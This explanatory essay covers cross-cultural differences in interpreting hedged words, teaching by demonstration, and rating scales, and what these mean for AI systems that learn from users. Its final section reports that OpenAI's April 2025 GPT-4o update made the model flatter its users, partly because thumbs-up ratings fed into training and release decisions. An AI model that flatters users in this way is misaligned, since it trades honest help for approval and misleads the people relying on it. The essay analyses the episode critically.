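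British participants read "quite" as weaker than Americans did, but only in negative descriptions, so the experiment gives little support to the popular idea that "quite good" is fainter praise in Britain. They took "quite difficult" as a milder complaint than Americans did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were allowing for understatement. They also did not reliably read more into "slightly" or "kind of".

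The second experiment, with 19 British and 20 American participants, turned Amy's remark into narration: "The tips are very helpful, and Amy thanks Lisa for it." A narrator has nobody to be polite to, so any difference caused by politeness should disappear. British and American ratings no longer differed for "very" but still differed for "quite", which suggests that "quite" has a different literal meaning in the two groups. Modifiers also seemed to change the ratings less in narration than in speech, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.13). One explanation is that listeners look for a reason when a speaker bothers to add a word.

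In the third experiment, 40 participants from the two countries rated how polite Amy was being. Weakening praise with "slightly" or "kind of" made her seem less polite. The two countries' ratings were highly correlated, and they helped predict how people had interpreted the phrases in the first experiment. But the differences between the countries' ratings did not explain the differences in interpretation (p = 0.60).

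### Nine explanations of the same ratings

Machino and colleagues then fitted a model to the ratings from the first experiment. The model assumes a speaker who weighs information, kindness and the effort of adding a modifier, but not self-presentation. The kindness of each phrase comes from the politeness ratings. The more effort a modifier takes, the more a listener concludes that it was worth adding.

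The model has 15 parameters. Twelve describe literal meanings, as a lower and an upper limit for each modifier and for descriptions without one. The other three are the cost of a modifier and the weights on information and kindness. In nine versions of the model, different parameters could take separate British and American values:

| What may differ between the countries | Parameters | Log loss | AIC | BIC |
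|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 11,250 | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on kindness | 16 | 11,250 | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Weight on information | 16 | 11,244 | 22,520 | 22,618 |
| Effort | 16 | 11,248 | 22,529 | 22,627 |
| Effort and weight on information | 17 | 11,236 | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 17 | 11,226 | 22,485 | 22,590 |
| Meaning of "very" | 17 | 11,227 | 22,489 | 22,593 |
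| All literal meanings | 27 | 11,219 | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 30 | 11,194 | 22,448 | 22,631 |

Log loss measures how badly a model predicts the ratings, so lower is better. A model with more parameters can always fit at least as well, so AIC and BIC double the loss and add a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 2 points for AIC and, with this amount of data, about 8 for BIC.

The version in which everything differs is clearly the best by AIC. The best version by BIC lets only the meaning of "quite" differ, and the one in which everything differs does worse than the one with no differences. The version that lets only the meaning of "very" differ comes within 3 BIC points of the "quite" version, so the table is poor evidence that "quite" is the word that matters.

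The evidence for different weights is strongest when literal meanings can already differ between the countries. Letting effort and the two weights differ too improves AIC by 43 points and BIC by 25. Machino and colleagues also took the best model and forced one parameter at a time to be the same in both countries. The log loss rose from 11,194 to 11,222 for effort and to 11,234 for the weight on information. These increases are exaggerated because the other parameters were not refitted. The version fitted from the start with shared effort and weights has a log loss of 11,219. None of the nine versions combines a different meaning of "quite" with different values for effort and the weight on information, though that would have been the obvious compromise.

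Kindness added almost nothing, as setting its weight to zero raised the log loss by at most two points. Machino and colleagues suspect that their politeness ratings also picked up sarcasm and exaggeration, or that using a single weight for a whole country hid differences within it. The missing self-presentation term may also matter, since it had a large weight in Yoon and colleagues' model. The result is therefore a poor reason to dismiss politeness, especially since the participants were interpreting remarks to other people and had no feelings of their own to protect.

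The cultural effect is also small. Letting everything differ between countries makes each of the roughly 3,400 ratings only about 1.6% more probable on average, so knowing a reader's country would barely help to predict a particular answer.

### Which part to correct

Suppose a British user tells an assistant that a paragraph is "quite confusing", and the assistant takes this as a stronger complaint than the user meant. If the assistant has the wrong literal meaning for "quite", the designer should change how it interprets that word for this user, but not how it interprets "slightly" or "very". If the weights or the effort are wrong, the assistant is misjudging how much to read into any added word. Its reading of every modified phrase then needs to change, and redefining "quite" would fix only one of them. If both kinds of error are present, a designer who attributes the whole misreading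 to one will overcorrect it.

A listener needs evidence from several words to tell which part is wrong, because a difference in meaning affects only one word, while a difference in weights affects others too. Scontras and colleagues describe an extension in which the listener is unsure what a word means to the speaker, and infers that meaning together with what the speaker has in mind. An assistant could in principle do the same for the weights, using many remarks by one person, without knowing the person's nationality. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) makes a related proposal, with separate parameters for what a partner is likely to mean and say, how reliably their words match their meaning, and how much they know. The paper sets out predictions that would test this proposal.

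Machino and colleagues' results are too limited to supply the corrections themselves. The first two experiments each had about 20 to 25 participants per country, everyone spoke English, and one set of parameters represented all Britons and another all Americans. Participants read invented remarks by characters such as Amy, so no American interpreted something a Briton had actually said. The experiments therefore show that readers interpret remarks differently, but not how often they misunderstand one another.

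### Other communities

Few researchers have fitted models of this kind to more than one culture. *Communicate to Play* (White, Pandey and Pan, 2024) comes closest to a system that adapts to its partner. It uses Codenames Duet, a cooperative game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words on a board it refers to. The data came from *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* (Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues, 2023), which collected 794 games in English by 153 players. In one example, a player gives the clue "slip" for "fall" and "drop", but the partner thinks of a slip of paper and picks "receipt" and "check".

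White and colleagues gave their clue-giver several literal listeners, one for each group of players. After every guess, the clue-giver updates its estimate of which listener best explains the partner's guesses, then chooses the next clue to suit that listener. The groups guessed differently. A model trained on American players matched 61.5% of other Americans' guesses, while one trained on players from other countries matched 56.1%.

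For whole games, however, White and colleagues grouped players by education, where the differences were largest. The adaptive clue-giver won more often than clue-givers with a single listener, but both partners were simulated. The groups also differed in what words brought to mind, which is closer to a difference in meaning than in politeness.

In *A Persona-Based Analysis of Politeness in Japanese and Spanish*, Yamada and Donatelli (2021) give a Bayesian account of how honorifics and forms of address build up a speaker's public image, though their aim is to describe the two languages.

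Communities can speak differently even when their word meanings and weights are the same. English speakers often say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would do, while Spanish speakers add an unnecessary colour less often. Waldon and Degen (2021), in *Modeling cross-linguistic production of referring expressions*, reproduce this difference with a model that builds phrases word by word and uses the same settings for both languages. In the version of Spanish they compare with English, adjectives follow the noun, so the listener already has more information when the speaker reaches the colour, and the extra word is less useful. A researcher who only counted adjectives might conclude that Spanish speakers care less about being clear, when word order alone could explain the difference.

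## Teaching styles, and systems that treat the user as a teacher

People can also show what they want instead of saying it. A user might paste in an old email as a model for a new one, or do part of a task and leave the rest to the system. The system can infer more from an example if the person chose it to teach, because a helpful teacher would have included anything else that mattered. If the pasted email has no greeting, a system that treats the user as a teacher may conclude that the user doesn't want greetings. But the user may have just picked the first email they found, or may expect a learner to ask about anything the example leaves out. How much a system should infer from an omission depends on how people teach, and researchers disagree about how much of teaching is the same across cultures.

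### Natural pedagogy

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely argue that humans evolved to teach and be taught in a particular way, which they call natural pedagogy. Hewlett and Roulette (2016) explain in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* that the teacher signals a lesson by making eye contact, pointing, saying the infant's name or using the sing-song voice that many adults use with babies. The infant then treats what follows as knowledge that applies to other situations. Csibra and Gergely think this evolved because someone who sees a tool in use may not be able to tell what it is for or which movements matter.

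Laboratory experiments with infants in Western countries give the theory some support. Wang and Meltzoff (2020), in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, describe one in which an adult switched on a light panel by touching it with her forehead. The 14-month-olds copied this odd method more often if the adult had communicated with them than if they had just happened to see her use it.

Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) argue in *The cultural evolution of teaching* that children learn how to teach from the people around them, and they doubt that infants inherit any trait specifically for being taught. Infants do not consistently prefer a direct gaze to an averted one, and many animals that never teach also pay attention to eye contact. Rats and some young birds like others to respond to them in turn, which suggests that this preference evolved for social bonding.

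If so, children's own teaching should follow local practice, and some evidence suggests it does. In industrialised countries, children who teach a game to another child rely mostly on spoken explanations by about the age of five. In an experiment in rural Vanuatu, children mostly taught by joining in and giving short commands until they were eight, and explanations became common only from nine. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that these differences alone would also fit an inherited instinct that is sensitive to its surroundings. A system that learns from users has to cope with the differences whatever their origin.

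### Short lessons in an Aka camp

Some anthropologists have claimed that people in small-scale societies hardly teach. The dispute is partly about what counts as teaching. David Lancy uses the word for something close to classroom instruction, while Hewlett and Roulette count anything a person does differently to help someone else learn.

Hewlett filmed ten Aka infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each. The Aka hunt and gather in the forests of central Africa. The recordings contain 112 episodes of teaching, about 11 an hour. The average episode lasted 20 seconds, and nearly half lasted less than three. Caregivers showed infants how to cut with a knife, dig for yams and hold a baby. They used natural pedagogy about four times an hour, although two of the infants received none. They explained something in words only six times in ten hours, and never used the sing-song voice. More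 often they pointed or moved the infant's body.

Few parents anywhere would explain much to a one-year-old, so the shortage of explanations is weak evidence of how the Aka teach older children or adults. Hewlett also filmed mostly when people were relaxing in camp, which may have raised the amount of teaching he recorded. Hewlett and Roulette suggest that the lessons may be short because the Aka respect one another's autonomy and avoid telling anyone, including children, what to do. But caregivers also gave the infants small errands, such as carrying something across the camp, more than once an hour, so respect for autonomy evidently allows some instructions.

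Adam Boyette and Barry Hewlett found that verbal instruction was more common among the Ngandu than among the Aka, though the Ngandu farm in the same part of the Central African Republic and deal regularly with the Aka. Brandl and colleagues cite this work and connect the difference with the more hierarchical values of Ngandu society.

Teaching also varies with the skill and the learner's age. Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues (2017), in *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, reviewed 58 publications on hunter-gatherers around the world. Parents give infants toy versions of tools, and older children learn mostly by playing, watching and joining in with one another. Adults start to directly teach difficult skills, such as hunting, when children reach adolescence. The same adult may therefore leave a young child to learn by watching but give a teenager detailed instructions.

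Schooling can also change teaching styles within a community. Quechua caregivers in Peru traditionally teach mostly by demonstrating, without words, and Maya caregivers in Guatemala tend to work with children as equals. According to Brandl and colleagues, caregivers in these communities who have spent longer at school use more verbal instruction and take charge more.

### Puzzles in Texas and Vanuatu

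Clegg, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching through collaboration*, gave the same task to caregivers and children in two very different places. They recruited American families at a children's museum in Austin, Texas, and ni-Vanuatu families on Tanna, an island in the South Pacific where most adults farm for their own needs and few have been to secondary school. The 125 pairs, with children aged three to eight, had to arrange plastic pieces to match shapes on two cards. The researchers divided the recordings into ten-second segments and noted who was doing the work and what the caregiver said and did:

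| Share of segments in which | Austin | Tanna |
|---|---|---|
| the caregiver directed the child | 53% | 28% |
| the child worked without direction | 29% | 19% |
| both worked on the same part | 14% | 28% |
| the caregiver worked and the child watched | 4% | 20% |
| the caregiver praised or encouraged the child | 33% | 4% |
| the caregiver prompted the child to think ahead | 32% | 2% |
| the caregiver told the child to do something | 37% | 44% |
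| the caregiver pointed | 39% | 36% |

Caregivers in the two places did not differ significantly in how often they pointed or gave instructions, but they differed greatly in how often they gave praise. On Tanna, 96% of segments contained no praise, so children there can hardly have learned how they were doing from its absence. A system that had learned from caregivers like those in Austin might interpret the same lack of praise as mild disapproval.

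The ni-Vanuatu caregivers also tended to take over when the task got harder. They worked while the child watched in 7% of the segments spent choosing pieces and 30% of those spent arranging them, compared with 2% and 6% in Austin. If a user takes over a task from a robot, the robot may infer that it did something wrong. But the caregivers on Tanna may have taken over to let the child watch the difficult part.

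Both groups wanted to finish the puzzles, and 95% of American pairs and 98% of ni-Vanuatu pairs completed both cards. But in separate interviews, most American caregivers said that adults are responsible for passing on knowledge, while most on Tanna said that children are responsible for learning by watching others. The different teaching styles may therefore reflect different preferences about how children should learn, as well as different ways of helping them.

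Clegg and colleagues caution against attributing the contrast to schooling alone, since Austin and Tanna also differ in wealth and work. Caregivers' own education did not predict how they taught within either group, but education varied little among the Americans, nearly all of whom had been to college. The researchers who classified the American recordings agreed only moderately about who was leading (kappa = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). This makes the smaller differences in the table less certain, but it is unlikely to explain the large gap in praise, which was measured with a different procedure.

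The tone of an instruction can vary too. *Helping Infants to Help* compares how mothers in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the United Kingdom get infants to help them. It reports that serious, insistent requests were most common in rural Uganda, while pleading and encouragement were most common in the United Kingdom. A listener used to British mothers might think a rural Ugandan mother was losing patience. But the mothers' styles were also related to how they valued obedience and autonomy, so again, mothers who word their requests differently may also want different things.

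### What children read into a lesson

Other experiments examine what learners conclude, particularly whether they assume that a teacher has shown them everything important.

Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, tested this with toddlers in the United States and in Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where adults rarely give young children explicit lessons. Their felt toy had four hidden features: a beeper, a buzzer, a mirror and an embroidered duck. An adult demonstrated only the beeper and then let the child play. A child who thinks the lesson was complete has less reason to look for the other features.

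In the first experiment, some American two-year-olds received a complete lesson. For others, the adult either broke off after the demonstration, saying she had forgotten to write something down, or seemed to set off the beeper by accident. Children spent 66% of their playing time on the beeper after the complete lesson, compared with 48% after the interrupted one and 47% after the accident. Even at two, they seemed to recognize whether a teacher had finished.

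The second experiment compared 36 Mayan children with 30 American children. The adult either looked at the child and said "Look, this is what my toy does", or pressed the beeper while talking on the phone and ignoring the child. Children in both communities spent a larger share of their time on the beeper after the lesson than after the phone call (p = 0.001), and there was no sign that the size of the effect differed between the communities.

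The results for the number of different things the children tried are a little less clear. That number fell from 5.5 after the phone call to 2.9 after the lesson among American children, and from 5.4 to 4.2 among Mayan children. The difference between the two drops could easily be chance (p = 0.275), but with only 15 to 19 children in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

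Age mattered only among the Mayan children. After a lesson, the older ones spent 85% of their time on the beeper and the younger ones 49%. Shneidman and colleagues suggest that this may be because Mayan adults talk to children more directly as they grow. They call the finding preliminary because only 17 Mayan children received the lesson.

Results on imitation are harder to interpret. Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward (2016), in *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age*, taught infants to use some objects and let them watch adults using others. Mayan infants imitated equally in both cases. American infants also didn't imitate more when taught, but those taught on their first visit imitated more overall than those who watched first.

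Wang and Meltzoff tested 210 four-year-olds in the Chinese city of Xuzhou with sequences of pointless actions, such as stroking a doorbell with a make-up brush before ringing it. Children copied these actions about as much whether or not the adult smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly. Wang and Meltzoff had expected this because, they say, Chinese parents give fewer such cues. But they tested no Western children, and some Western children also copy pointless actions without teaching cues.

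The form of the lesson can matter as much as who receives it. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* cites evidence that a teacher's open-ended question can convey what is relevant without discouraging a child from exploring further. The toy experiments also do not establish what the children took the omission to mean. They may have thought the toy did nothing else, that the beeper was the best part, or that they were not supposed to touch the rest. The missing greeting in the email is similarly ambiguous, since the user may dislike greetings or may never have thought about them.

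A machine taught by a person is a learner, like a child in a lesson. Many children assume that a lesson is complete, but that assumption can be wrong. The machine needs an estimate of how often its teachers leave out things that matter, because this varies between teachers.

### When the learner is a machine

Many systems learn from people who are not trying to teach. For example, a self-driving car can learn from ordinary drivers by inferring the goals that would explain how they drive, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a version for people who know that the machine is learning.

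"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats the problem of learning what a person wants as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what earns it. This gives the person a reason to act in ways that inform the robot, and the robot a reason to learn from those actions. In a simple version, the person first demonstrates a task, the robot then acts on its own, and the payoff depends on how well the robot does.

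In this game, Milli and Dragan distinguish a literal human, who just does the task well, from a pedagogic human, who chooses a demonstration that will inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic. These assumptions are speaker models for actions instead of words.

In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both kinds of human use the pavement.

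Suppose the robot sees the person use the pavement, and that beforehand grass was as likely to be allowed as forbidden. For the literal robot, the chance that grass is allowed is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or one in three.

The pedagogic robot concludes there is zero chance that the grass is allowed, because a teacher would have used it if it were. This robot learns more than the literal robot if the person was teaching, but it is wrongly certain if the person just preferred the pavement.

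Some invented payoffs show what this can cost. Say that crossing the grass earns 3 points if it is allowed and loses 1 if it is not, while using the pavement earns nothing. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot still crosses the grass, because a one-in-three chance of 3 points outweighs a two-in-three chance of losing 1. The pedagogic robot crosses only if the person did. Their average payoffs are:

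| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan prove that, apart from possible ties, the pedagogic robot has both the best and the worst result in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff.

### A three-line proof

Write H0 and R0 for the literal human and robot, H1 and R1 for the pedagogic ones, and U(H, R) for the payoff when human H is paired with robot R. The proof assumes that each robot is the best possible response to the human it expects. It doesn't require the pedagogic human to be a perfect teacher, only to do at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. Then:

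U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.

U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 does at least as well as H0 with R0.

U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

Together, these lines imply that a pedagogic robot learning from a literal human does no better than any other pairing, including the opposite mistake, in which a literal robot learns from a pedagogic human. If a designer doesn't know which kind of human the robot will meet, the literal robot has the better worst case.

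With the payoffs above, which robot does better on average depends on how many people are pedagogic. The literal robot always averages 1 point, while the pedagogic robot averages more if over a third of the people it meets are pedagogic. A designer who knows how common teaching is among the users can therefore have good reason to choose the pedagogic robot, provided that those users' teaching fits the model.

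### Sixty people in a gridworld

Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues to check whether people do teach as expected. Sixty people recruited online moved around a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty for stepping on it, which gives eight possible reward functions (2 × 2 × 2). Participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents a point.

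One group earned points only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that someone would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours on the way to the goal and to circle repeatedly over safe tiles.

Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to a literal robot and a pedagogic robot. Each robot started by assigning equal probability to all eight reward functions, updated the probabilities after every move, and guessed the most probable one at the end. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

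Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the people who were teaching. The difference was not statistically significant, but the pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did when Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the model assumed.

One reason is that people told to teach did not all teach in the same way. The literal model fit 89.7% of the literal group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

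They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from one move to the next. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time when everyone had the same half-and-half mixture, and 90% of the time when the mixture was estimated separately for each person. Differences between people reduced its accuracy more than their average departure from the robot's model of them.

But this explains only part of the surprising result. Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify. Giving the pedagogic robot the mixed model did not help either, although that model predicted people's moves much better.

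### Teachers with another learner in mind

Differences in teaching style between communities would presumably make it harder for a pedagogic robot to infer rewards, since differences between individuals already did. Milli and Dragan did not compare communities in their gridworld experiment, so its results cannot show how much harder. A direct test would have people from communities with different teaching styles demonstrate the same tasks, and measure how accurately each robot inferred the rewards.

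The theorem can't replace that test, because its second line assumes that a person who is teaching does at least as well with the literal robot as a person who is not. People learned to teach with children, pupils or colleagues, and their habits suit those learners. Brandl and colleagues report, for example, that Chinese teachers often expect students to notice what they have not understood and ask about it, while American teachers are expected to monitor students' understanding and anticipate difficulties. A teacher who expects questions can leave a lot out of a demonstration without misleading a learner who knows to ask.

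In the grass example, such a teacher would always demonstrate on the pavement and wait for the learner to ask about the grass. If crossing the grass when it is allowed earned only 1 point instead of 3, the literal robot would also stay off the grass after seeing the pavement route, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 point would no longer outweigh the risk of losing 1. It would earn an average of 0.25 points with a literal human, who sometimes walks on the grass, but nothing with this teacher, who never does.

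The pedagogic robot also earns 0.25 with a literal human. A literal robot with a real teacher can therefore do worse than the pairing that the theorem ranks last. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the teacher doesn't fit its definition of a pedagogic human. For the guarantee to hold, the human must not only try to teach but also teach in a way that suits the robot.

The pedagogic robot earns nothing with this teacher either. At the original 3 points it still earns nothing, while the literal robot earns an average of 1. Other teaching habits would reverse the result. Someone who always uses the grass when it is allowed, out of a habit of showing learners everything, is easier for the pedagogic robot to learn from. The best assumption depends on what people's omissions usually mean, which the proof cannot establish.

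Children can learn how much a particular teacher leaves out if they know what the lesson could have covered. Shneidman and colleagues describe experiments by Hyowon Gweon and others in which a teacher demonstrated one function of a toy. Children rated the teacher lower if the toy turned out to have four functions than if it had only one. When the same teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy, the children who had seen the incomplete lesson explored the new toy more. They could judge the teacher only because they knew what the first toy could do. A system that sees only a user's examples has nothing to compare them with, so it can't learn in this way how much the user leaves out.

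## How ratings and feedback buttons are used in different countries

Ratings can be misinterpreted, as hints and incomplete lessons can, even though a system only has to count them. Everyone sees the same five stars or two thumbs, but each person decides how good a reply must be to deserve four stars, and survey researchers have found that people in different communities decide this differently.

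### Ends, middles and agreement

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. *Response style differences in cross-national research* (Harzing, Brown and colleagues, 2012) compares extreme responding, a preference for the ends of the scale, with midpoint responding, a preference for the centre. Another response style, acquiescence, is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. A user who agrees that an assistant's replies are too long, and later that they are too short, is probably acquiescing.

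The same response habit can raise or lower an assistant's average rating. Extreme responding raises the average if most people like the assistant, because some fours become fives, and lowers it if most people dislike the assistant, because some twos become ones. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, makes the assistant look better if the survey's statements praise it and worse if they criticise it.

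Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, measured two of these habits in 5,162 high-school students. The students answered 57 questions about school, their parents and themselves on seven-point scales. On average they chose the midpoint and the ends this often:

| | Students | Midpoint | Either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai, Japan | 944 | 30% | 23% |
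| Taipei, Taiwan | 1,357 | 26% | 22% |
| Edmonton and Calgary, Canada | 687 | 22% | 23% |
| Minneapolis and Fairfax County, United States | 2,174 | 21% | 26% |

The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint of the scale more often than the Americans and Canadians did. The Americans chose the ends more often than the other groups, while the Canadians used them about as the Japanese did. Judging by the published test statistics, differences between the samples explain about 10% of the variation in midpoint use and 2% of the variation in use of the ends, so most of the variation was between students in the same place.

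In a smaller group from Japan, Taiwan and the United States, students who endorsed individualism more strongly used the ends of the rating scale slightly more (correlations of 0.21 to 0.24) and the midpoint slightly less. This may be partly circular, because the students reported their individualism on the same kind of scale. Most of those answers were above the midpoint, so a habit of choosing the ends would have raised a student's individualism score.

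To see how much these habits distorted comparisons, Chen and colleagues merged the three points on each side of the midpoint, and then also dropped the midpoint answers. Japanese and American students had differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions. They still differed on 46 after the first change and 47 after the second. The number of significant differences between Canadians and Americans, however, fell from 27 to 16. Response styles had little effect on comparisons between groups that differed a lot, but they could create or exaggerate a difference between groups that mostly agreed.

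In 2006, Anne-Wil Harzing published a mail survey that extended this research to 26 countries. According to *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, she found that people chose the ends of the scale more often and the midpoint less often where extraversion was higher. Her work also suggests that questionnaires in English make countries look more alike, either because people adapt to the culture they associate with English or because they are less confident in a foreign language. The same may happen when people rate a chatbot in English and it isn't their first language.

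Response styles also vary within a country. Chen and colleagues cite studies from 1984 in which Jerald Bachman and Patrick O'Malley found that Black American adolescents were more likely than white ones to choose "agree" over "mostly agree". Bachman and O'Malley suggested that this might account for the self-esteem differences researchers often reported between the two groups.

These findings don't give designers a fixed correction for each nationality. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras, 2006) found that national differences in response style changed with the format of the question. The subject of the question also mattered in a 2002 study by Lee and colleagues, who recruited Chinese, Japanese and American shoppers at supermarkets. The Chinese and Japanese participants chose the midpoint more often on questions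 that involved admitting to a positive emotion. Satisfaction with a chatbot might be such an emotion, but a habit that appears only with some questions is hard to measure by asking different ones.

### Compared with whom?

People can also answer differently because they have different standards in mind. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect. They imagine one country where the average man is 5 feet 8 inches tall and another where he is 6 feet. A man of 5 feet 9 inches in the first country feels a little tall, while a man of 5 feet 11 inches in the second feels a little short, so the shorter man will rate his own height higher.

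Ratings of AI replies could go wrong in the same way. A user whose previous assistants wrote clumsily in their language might give an adequate reply five stars, while an English speaker used to better replies gives one of the same quality three. The company would then see high ratings in the languages that its competitors, and perhaps its own earlier models, had handled worst.

Experts agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, meaning that they more readily put a group's goals before their own, but Heine and colleagues noted that questionnaires about traits, attitudes and values did not show this. When the researchers changed whom participants compared themselves with, the expected difference grew. The difference was also larger between people of different cultural backgrounds living in one country, who presumably had more similar standards, than between people in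 different countries.

The questionnaire results are puzzling only if the experts were right that Japanese people are more collectivist than Americans. Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka have argued that the evidence does not support this common view. If they are right, the questionnaires may have been accurate. The experiment on comparison groups is more persuasive because it shows that people's answers depend on whom they compare themselves with, whether or not Japanese people are more collectivist.

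*What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* (2008) found that behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness in a country correlated strongly with perceptions of its national character, but not with how its people rated their own or their peers' conscientiousness. The paper attributes this to people judging themselves and their peers by local standards.

*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes how much the reference-group effect matters. In the two large international surveys it uses, people in richer countries rated their own social and economic position much higher than people in poorer countries did. If people had compared themselves only with their compatriots, average ratings should have been unrelated to national wealth. This is good evidence against a complete reference-group effect, but a partial one could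 shrink the differences between countries without removing them. People also have some idea of how rich their country is, and "upper class" is a familiar label, whereas a user choosing between three and four stars has less information to guide the choice.

### When the style is part of the attitude

Response styles may reflect real differences between people, although researchers who correct for them usually treat them as error. *Response Styles and Personality Traits* cites studies that link extreme responding to decisiveness, extraversion and intolerance of ambiguity. Decisive people, for example, may choose "strongly agree" because they have firmer opinions. Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) reports that people who had learned more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, though not to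 questions about performance. She thinks they were probably more confident. Removing their extreme answers as bias would also remove evidence of what they knew.

Wanting to look good can distort people's ratings of themselves. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) reanalysed ratings from Japan and the United States and found a strong halo bias among Americans, who tended to rate themselves favourably on desirable traits in general. After correction for this bias, the Japanese scored higher than Americans on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness to experience, and lower on neuroticism and agreeableness. This result depends on the statistical model separating flattering answers from accurate ones, which is difficult because a person may truly have several good qualities.

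Machino and colleagues adjusted for each person's average and spread, which was reasonable in a study of what "quite" means. But if a company adjusted satisfaction ratings this way, a user who disliked every reply would end up with the same average as one who liked them all.

### Equal satisfaction, unequal thumbs

Suppose two groups of users are equally satisfied with an assistant's replies, with satisfaction spread evenly from 0 to 10 in each group. Users in the lenient group press thumbs-down when their satisfaction is below 2, and users in the strict group when it is below 4. Otherwise, both press thumbs-up. Lenient users then give a thumbs-down to 20% of the replies, and strict users to 40%.

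A company that sees only the percentages may conclude that it serves the strict users badly, and it could be right. If these users pressed thumbs-down below 2 like everyone else, but their satisfaction ranged evenly from 0 to 5, they would also disapprove of 40% of replies. The company should then improve the assistant for them, whereas in the original case they are as happy as anyone. The company can't find out which case it is in by collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because both cases produce the same percentages.

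Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also rank replies in the wrong order. Suppose a lenient user gives a thumbs up to a reply with a satisfaction of 3, while a strict user gives a thumbs down to another reply with a satisfaction of 3.5. A reward model trained on these two ratings, without information about the users, will learn to score the less satisfying reply higher.

Asking each person to choose between two replies avoids this problem. If one reply gives a person a satisfaction of 3 and the other gives them 5, they will choose the other whether they are strict or lenient. In symbols, a person's rating is

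r = g(s)

where s is the person's satisfaction and g is their own way of turning satisfaction into a rating. If g never falls as s rises, a person cannot give a lower rating to the reply they like better. A direct choice depends only on which s is larger, so g no longer matters. The person also brings the same reference group to both replies. When the ratings come from two people, the one with the higher rating may be more satisfied or may just have a more generous g.

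The protection weakens if annotators must also say how much better the chosen reply is, as they do in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 preference data. Suppose two of three annotators avoid the ends of scales and call reply A slightly better than reply B, which counts as one point each. The third tends to use the ends and calls B much better, which counts as three. The average favours B by a third of a point, although most of the annotators prefer A. That may be the right result if the third annotator really cares more, but it is a mistake if that annotator calls everything "much better".

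A choice between two replies also has weaknesses, since it doesn't show whether a person thought both were good or both were useless. It doesn't help if people misread the request or choose the reply on the left out of habit. And when two communities want different things, their choices will conflict however carefully the company collects them.

### How thumbs reach a model

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, shows that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can affect training. OpenAI considered the ratings a useful extra signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its early assessment, several changes, including the use of these ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

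In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and points out that such a model has to learn from single replies instead of pairs. If so, it lacked the protection of having one person choose between two replies. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

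OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to decide what to release. In its A/B tests, a small number of users try a new version, and the company looks at their ratings, their choices between replies and how they use the product. Some expert testers had felt that the April model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

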